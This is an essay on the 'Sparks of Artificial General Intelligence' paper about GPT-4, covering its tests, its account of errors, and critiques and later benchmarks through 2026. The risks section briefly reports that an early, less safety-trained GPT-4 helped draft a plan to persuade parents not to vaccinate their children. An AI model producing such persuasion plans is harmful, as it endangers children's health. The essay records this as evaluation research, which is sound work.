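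GPT-4 also invented facts. When asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it confidently answered gate C2, but the restaurant is among the B gates. Bubeck thought that such errors, known as hallucinations, were related to creativity, because in both cases the model produces something it was not given. He warned against using GPT-4 for critical tasks.

The tests with software tools had mixed results. GPT-4 could read a description of functions invented for the test and use them to solve a problem. But when one function returned a character by counting from the end of a word, and another joined pieces of text in reverse, the model used both as if they worked normally.

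GPT-4 did not retain anything it learned from such a description in later conversations, and only training it again could teach it something permanently. It also could not prove theorems that mathematicians had not already proved. Bubeck said that proving a new theorem would be the clearest demonstration of intelligence, and later models have done it.

### One word at a time

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" attributed the arithmetic errors and the failed poem to the way a language model produces text. GPT-4 chose one short piece of text, roughly a word, added it to the existing text, and used the result to choose the next. It could not change an earlier word or write out intermediate steps privately. To answer 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 directly, it had to find both products and add them before it wrote the first digit. If it wrote "28 + 64" first, it could use those results in the next step.

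The same explanation accounts for the poem, since the first line was fixed before the model generated the last. It accounts less well for the missing memory, which results from the model's parameters staying the same after training. The wrong airport gate has more to do with the information the model had than with the order in which it wrote.

Bubeck distinguished between learning to predict the next word and writing one word at a time. He thought learning to predict the next word might be enough to produce intelligence, because a system has to find general principles to predict a huge variety of text. As evidence, he described a Microsoft Research experiment with two neural networks. The one trained only on systems of equations with three variables could not solve systems with four or five, but the one trained on the same equations and Wikipedia could. He considered writing one word at a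 time more limiting, because a writer needs to plan ahead and go back to fix mistakes.

Based on this diagnosis, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" suggested letting a model use outside tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and giving it a long-term memory and a way to keep learning. It also proposed adding a slower process to oversee the one that quickly produces words, much as people think over their first impulse. It said that more complete versions of AGI might need a new paradigm "that moves beyond next-word prediction".

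To catch invented facts, the researchers tried having a second session of GPT-4 check the work of the first. Bubeck expected this to solve the problem for tasks such as summaries, where the checker can compare the result with the original text. For questions about the wider world, the checker has nothing to compare the answer with, and he did not know whether large language models could ever fully overcome the problem.

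### Risks and society

The discussion of risk in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is mostly about how people might misuse GPT-4 or be harmed by its errors. In one test, the researchers asked an early version of the model, which lacked some of the public version's safety training, for a plan to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children. The model suggested online platforms to use and emotional appeals to make. The example shows that it would help with persuasion at scale, though the researchers did not measure whether the plan would have worked.

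The researchers also tested for bias by having the model write about people in various occupations. Its choice of "he" or "she" reflected the existing imbalance between men and women in each job. They expected effects on employment, including in professions that require long training, and warned of an "AI divide" between people with access to powerful models and people without it.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" made its most consequential remark on safety in a short passage about future research. GPT-4 had no goals of its own, and the paper called giving language models agency and intrinsic motivation a fascinating and important direction. It said this would require great care, because such a system might act on its own in the world and improve itself through repeated cycles of learning. Bubeck raised a similar concern with Microsoft Research. He thought models would need to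 run their own experiments to discover new facts, but asked whether people really wanted to give them that ability, since some experiments could involve running code or using the internet.

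## Objections to the paper and how they stand, 2023 to 2026

The Sparks paper drew criticism within a day, but its claim spread. Soon afterwards an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, cited it as evidence that AI was becoming "human competitive at general tasks". The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, noticed the citation when they went through the letter's footnotes on their podcast. The episode, *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), also contains two of the main objections to the paper.

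### A claim too loose to be wrong

Gary Marcus, a scientist and longtime critic of language models, published a reply the day after the paper came out. He called the claim silly because it was "entirely open to interpretation", and asked whether a calculator or Siri might also count as an early yet incomplete AGI.

The calculator is a poor comparison because Bubeck and colleagues based their claim on GPT-4's breadth. Besides doing arithmetic, it could write programs and answer questions about law and medicine. But Marcus was right that they had set no threshold. They admitted that GPT-4 fell short in some of the abilities in their definition and never said how far a system could fall short and still count as an early AGI, so no experiment could have proved them wrong.

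Marcus has since co-authored a paper with a definition of AGI that a system can clearly fail to meet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires full marks in ten abilities and gives GPT-4 a total of 27%. By that standard GPT-4 was not a complete AGI, though nobody had claimed it was. Whether 27% is enough for an "early version" is still a matter of judgment.

### A model that outsiders could not examine

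Marcus was more worried about secrecy. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's design nor its training data, so outside scientists could not tell whether the model had solved a problem or seen it before. He compared the companies to a crank who wants scientific credit for an invention but will show only its output. He also relayed a warning from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a new test might work only once, because the next version of the model could have trained on it.

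The best reply is that OpenAI released a public version of GPT-4 in the same month, so anyone could try the tests on that version. This worked as a check where the Sparks paper gave success rates. For example, Hou and Ji's coding results on the public model were close to the paper's.

The drawings and conversations were harder to check with the released GPT-4. Bubeck himself said that safety training had made the unicorns worse, so differences between the early and released versions could always explain a failure to reproduce a result. The objection still stands for results that depend on early GPT-4, and only OpenAI could resolve it.

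### Examples that the authors chose and graded

Bubeck and colleagues picked most of their examples themselves and knew which model had written each answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tried their stacking test with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a full glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the glass on top. A single bad answer is no stronger evidence than a single good one, but this one shows that GPT-4's success with the eggs was a poor guide to how it would do with other objects.

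The grading could also be generous. In one proof that the authors called correct, GPT-4 had two numbers x and y with g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy, and had assumed that g(x) > x². It needed to show that g(y) < y², but it asserted without proof that otherwise the sum would be more than 2xy.

The assertion is true. If g(y) were at least y², the sum would be more than x² + y², which is never less than 2xy because (x − y)² cannot be negative. But GPT-4 gave no reason for this step, the trickiest in the proof, so a reader cannot tell whether the model had one, and a strict examiner would have called the proof incomplete.

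Bender and Hanna objected that the tests had no construct validity, meaning that nobody had shown the tests measured what they were supposed to measure. A bar exam samples the knowledge a person needs to practise law, but that does not make it a test of anything useful in a language model. Bubeck had partly conceded this in his remarks about job interviews.

The problem remains unresolved. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about newer tests that adapt human intelligence tests for machines, including those by Hendrycks and colleagues. Decades of using a test on people cannot establish that its scores mean the same thing for a machine.

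Gehrke and his co-authors could answer that they were exploring an unfamiliar system to find out what it could do. Their examples are good enough for that purpose, but not to support the claim of near-human performance.

### Changing the rules of familiar tasks

Contamination is hard to rule out when the training data is secret. Inventing new questions, as Bubeck and colleagues did, solves only part of the problem, because a new question may have a familiar solution. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues instead changed a rule in each of eleven tasks while keeping the method of solving it the same. A model that had learned the general method should do about as well as before, and one that relied on habits from its training data should do worse.

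Addition is the clearest example. Base 9 has no digit 9, so one carries at nine instead of ten, and 27 + 35 makes 63 instead of 62. Wu and colleagues gave the public GPT-4 of March 2023 1,000 two-digit sums in each base. They also asked it easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that it had understood the change.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the tasks when they told GPT-4 to think step by step.

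| Task | Change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Understood the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Work out the result of a Python program | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
| Write code that draws an object | The object is upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
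| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

On the altered chess task, GPT-4 did little better than guessing, which would score 50%. The drawing task, which included a unicorn, is the closest to Bubeck's unicorn test. GPT-4 drew a recognizable unicorn the right way up but struggled when it had to turn the animal. The Sparks paper had already reported a similar failure with reversed text functions.

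GPT-4 did more than recite, however. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. The better it did on the usual version of a task, the better it tended to do on the altered one. Wu and colleagues concluded that one model can both reason and recite. People would probably make mistakes in base 9 too, at least when hurried. The researchers expected people to manage with enough time, but did not test this.

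False-belief stories give a similar result. In February 2023, before GPT-4 was public, Ullman showed in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* that small changes to the stories could make earlier models fail. One change made the misleadingly labelled container transparent, so that the character could see what was inside. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered such stories a little at a time to find the cause. The models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This is a gap in common sense about seeing, and may have little to do with understanding beliefs.

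According to a survey, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched people on standard false-belief stories and beat them on tests of irony. But the tasks were probably in its training data, and large models that passed the original version of one story did not always pass a reworded version. Bubeck's remark that he could not tell GPT-4's understanding of other minds from an adult's was therefore too strong.

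The contamination objection is largely right. GPT-4 had some general ability in these tasks, but anyone who saw only its scores on the familiar versions would have overestimated that ability.

### Microsoft's interest in the result

Marcus also called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and predicted that its main claim would not survive peer review. Microsoft had invested more than a billion dollars in OpenAI. In the tweet announcing the paper, which Bender and Hanna read out on their podcast, Bubeck said that the researchers had received early access to GPT-4 "for our work on @Bing", Microsoft's search engine. The researchers were assessing a model that their employer was putting into its product. Gehrke had the same conflict of interest, since he directed one of Microsoft's laboratories and had a senior role in Teams.

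A financial interest does not make a result false. Bubeck and colleagues published many of GPT-4's failures, some of them embarrassing, and the coding results held up when outsiders checked similar results. The conflict of interest matters more where the authors used their judgement to choose the examples, grade the answers and put "artificial general intelligence" in the title, and readers had good reason to discount those parts.

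### The 1994 editorial

Bender and Hanna traced the paper's definition of intelligence to an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which 51 others signed. It was first published in the Wall Street Journal in December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about IQ and social inequality. The editorial stated that intelligence tests were not biased against Black Americans, and that Black and Hispanic Americans scored somewhat lower on average than white Americans. Bender and Hanna called this racist. Bender argued that testing partly measures how comfortable a child is with the way white middle-class families talk.

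None of the experiments on GPT-4 depends on these claims. Taking the same list of abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, from a less contentious source would not change any of the results. The objection is still a fair criticism of the scholarship, because "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" presented the editorial as a broad definition from 52 psychologists when many other definitions were available.

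They also made little use of the research behind it. Psychologists speak of general intelligence partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this research. A language model's abilities need not go together this way. Early GPT-4, for example, could put Euclid's proof into rhyme but got 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 wrong.

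### What later models settle

Hendrycks and colleagues measured this unevenness. They defined AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range of its abilities and its skill in each. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results, and scored each out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
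| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4's total is low partly because of vision and hearing. If those two abilities are excluded, it scores 27 points out of 80, still only about a third. The zero for reasoning is more damaging to the Sparks paper, because that category includes planning and understanding other people's beliefs. Bubeck and colleagues had admitted that GPT-4 was weak at planning but regarded understanding beliefs as one of its strengths. The equal weights are a choice, however, and different weights would give a different total.

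Early GPT-4 often failed at short sums, but by 2025 GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics. In July 2026 the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems have also proved new theorems, which was the test Bubeck had set.

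Planning also seems to have improved, judging by GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning. Long-term memory had not improved by late 2025. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing what it learned, and its retrieval score, which also covers avoiding invented facts, was no better than GPT-4's.

The Sparks paper did well as a forecast. Calling GPT-4 an early version of artificial general intelligence implied that later systems of the same general kind would fill in what was missing, and in mathematics and reasoning they have. The paper's suggestion that progress might require moving beyond next-word prediction is harder to judge. Language models still produce text piece by piece, but developers now train many of them to work through a problem at length before they answer, which is close to the slower, supervising process the paper proposed.

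Later successes cannot show whether the evidence of 2023 justified the claim, because they belong to different models with different training. That evidence showed that GPT-4 was much more broadly capable than earlier language models, but not that it performed near human level across mathematics, vision, law and psychology. Most of the tests had no success rate, and the scores on familiar tasks partly reflected familiarity. The authors guessed well where the technology was going but overstated how much of it they had already seen.

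### The dispute over AGI since 2025

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that "pure scaling" (making models bigger and training them on more data) had failed to produce AGI after about half a trillion dollars of investment. That December, he told a conference that language models were useful but only a "dress rehearsal" for AGI. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) also reports his view that the models cannot really be aligned, that is, made to behave reliably as people intend.

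Gary Marcus's record on specific failures is weak. The LessWrong post *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 could not solve, and GPT-3 later solved most of them. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 could not solve, and a year later GPT-4 solved most of those. The models may have learned some of the answers from training on his published lists. Even so, a current model's failure on a problem has been a poor sign of a permanent limit. His claim about scaling is easier to defend, because besides scaling up models, developers have changed how they train them and how long they let them reason.

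Others think AGI has already arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who concluded that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. They argued that people resist this conclusion because they are confused about the term and biased towards human forms of intelligence. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also depends largely on the definition of AGI. A system that cannot form lasting memories fails the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, however well it does at mathematics or other tasks.

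In a December 2025 episode, Bender and Hanna called both the Sparks paper and *A Definition of AGI* "paper shaped" objects. They repeated an argument from the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell that AGI has no defined scope and so cannot be a valid engineering goal. A score out of 100 partly answers that objection, if one accepts that the tests measure the right things in a machine.

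### Gehrke since 2023

Gehrke left his post as director of the Redmond lab in 2023 and went to work on "AI modeling and infrastructure" for the Microsoft Copilots, the company's AI assistants. An October 2024 copy of his Microsoft profile also still lists him as head of machine learning for the service behind Teams. By then he was helping to build the kind of products that GPT-4 had made possible. Microsoft has since shifted towards developing its own large models. The profile is too old to show whether Gehrke is involved in that work or what post he holds in December 2026.

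Bubeck and Lee gave the interviews explaining the paper and answering doubts about it. Gehrke, one of the fourteen authors, shares responsibility for the paper but not for the stronger claims Bubeck made in interviews.

Gehrke also signed the *Cambridge Report on Database Research* (2025) with dozens of other database researchers. The report, which followed a meeting in October 2023, discusses the growing effect of generative AI on their field, along with cloud computing, new hardware and data governance. Because so many people signed it, it is better evidence of what database researchers agreed on than of Gehrke's own opinion of language models.
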